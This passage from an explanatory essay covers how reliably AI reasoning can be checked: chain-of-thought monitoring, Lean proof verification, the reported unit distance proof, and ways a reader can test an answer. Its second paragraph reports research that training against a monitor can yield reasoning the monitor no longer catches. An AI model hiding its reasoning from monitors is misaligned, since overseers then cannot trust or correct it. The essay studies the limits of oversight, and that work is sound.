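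It is harder to tell which tasks require written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 could do arithmetic with five dependent operations without writing any of them, so a monitor can't assume that a model would have to write out a short plan. Models will probably become able to do more tasks without written reasoning.

Training can also change how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored. Yeadon and colleagues cite work showing that training a model against a monitor can produce reasoning that the monitor no longer catches, while *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a training objective for making reasoning easier to monitor. A measurement on one model may therefore not hold for the next, even if the two are equally capable.

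### What a proof checker does differently

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that software can check. A user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and Lean checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms or results that it has already checked. It rejects a proof with an invalid step, even if the proof sounds plausible or its conclusion is correct. If the user marks a missing part with a placeholder, Lean reports that the proof is incomplete.

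A Lean proof can still be short because Lean can fill in missing steps by calculation. For example, if a file contains the statement 17 × 24 − 39 = 369 and an instruction to verify it by calculation, Lean accepts it even if the file leaves out the intermediate result, 408. If the statement gives 371 instead, the proof fails. A proof also fails if it leaves out a step that Lean can't fill in.

Only some AI systems for mathematics use such a checker. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, according to Quanta Magazine. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. When Quanta's writer asked whether Lean might have verified the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

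Without a formal check, mathematicians had to read the argument themselves. Sun and colleagues cite a paper in which nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and W. T. Gowers, comment on the result. OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, which two experts produced with another model's help. Outsiders therefore can't see every step the model took to find the proof, but they don't need those steps to check the proof, because the validity of a complete proof doesn't depend on how it was found.

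Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean. Someone would first have to translate the question into exact statements, and a checker can only verify what they wrote. If a clerk enters 16 boxes instead of 17, Lean will confirm an answer that is correct for 16. For a hiring decision or a moral judgement, people don't agree on the axioms. Programs come closer, since a developer can run them against tests, but passing tests doesn't prove a program works on every input.

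### What a reader can check

A reader without a proof checker can still look for the result of each operation announced in the output. In word problems, the reader can also check whether the solution uses every relevant number in the question. The solution about Henry's bike trip never mentions the 15 miles, which reveals the missing subtraction. Some questions include irrelevant numbers, so an unused number is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove a mistake.

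A reader can check whether the reasoning rules out other answers by substituting one and looking for a statement that becomes false. In the full solution to the pens problem, replacing 369 with 359 gives the false equation 408 − 39 = 359. In the last-digit guess, the same change contradicts nothing. The answer of 20 trucks in Jeff's problem passes this test despite the invented principles, since 19 trucks and 38 cars make 57 vehicles instead of 60, and 21 trucks and 42 cars make 63.

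Both checks require some knowledge of the subject. Someone who can't judge a claim about the tension in an elastic rope won't know whether the claim rules out other shapes. They could ask for the best argument against the answer as well as the argument for it, or follow a link to a source. In the experiment with Theta, people opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.
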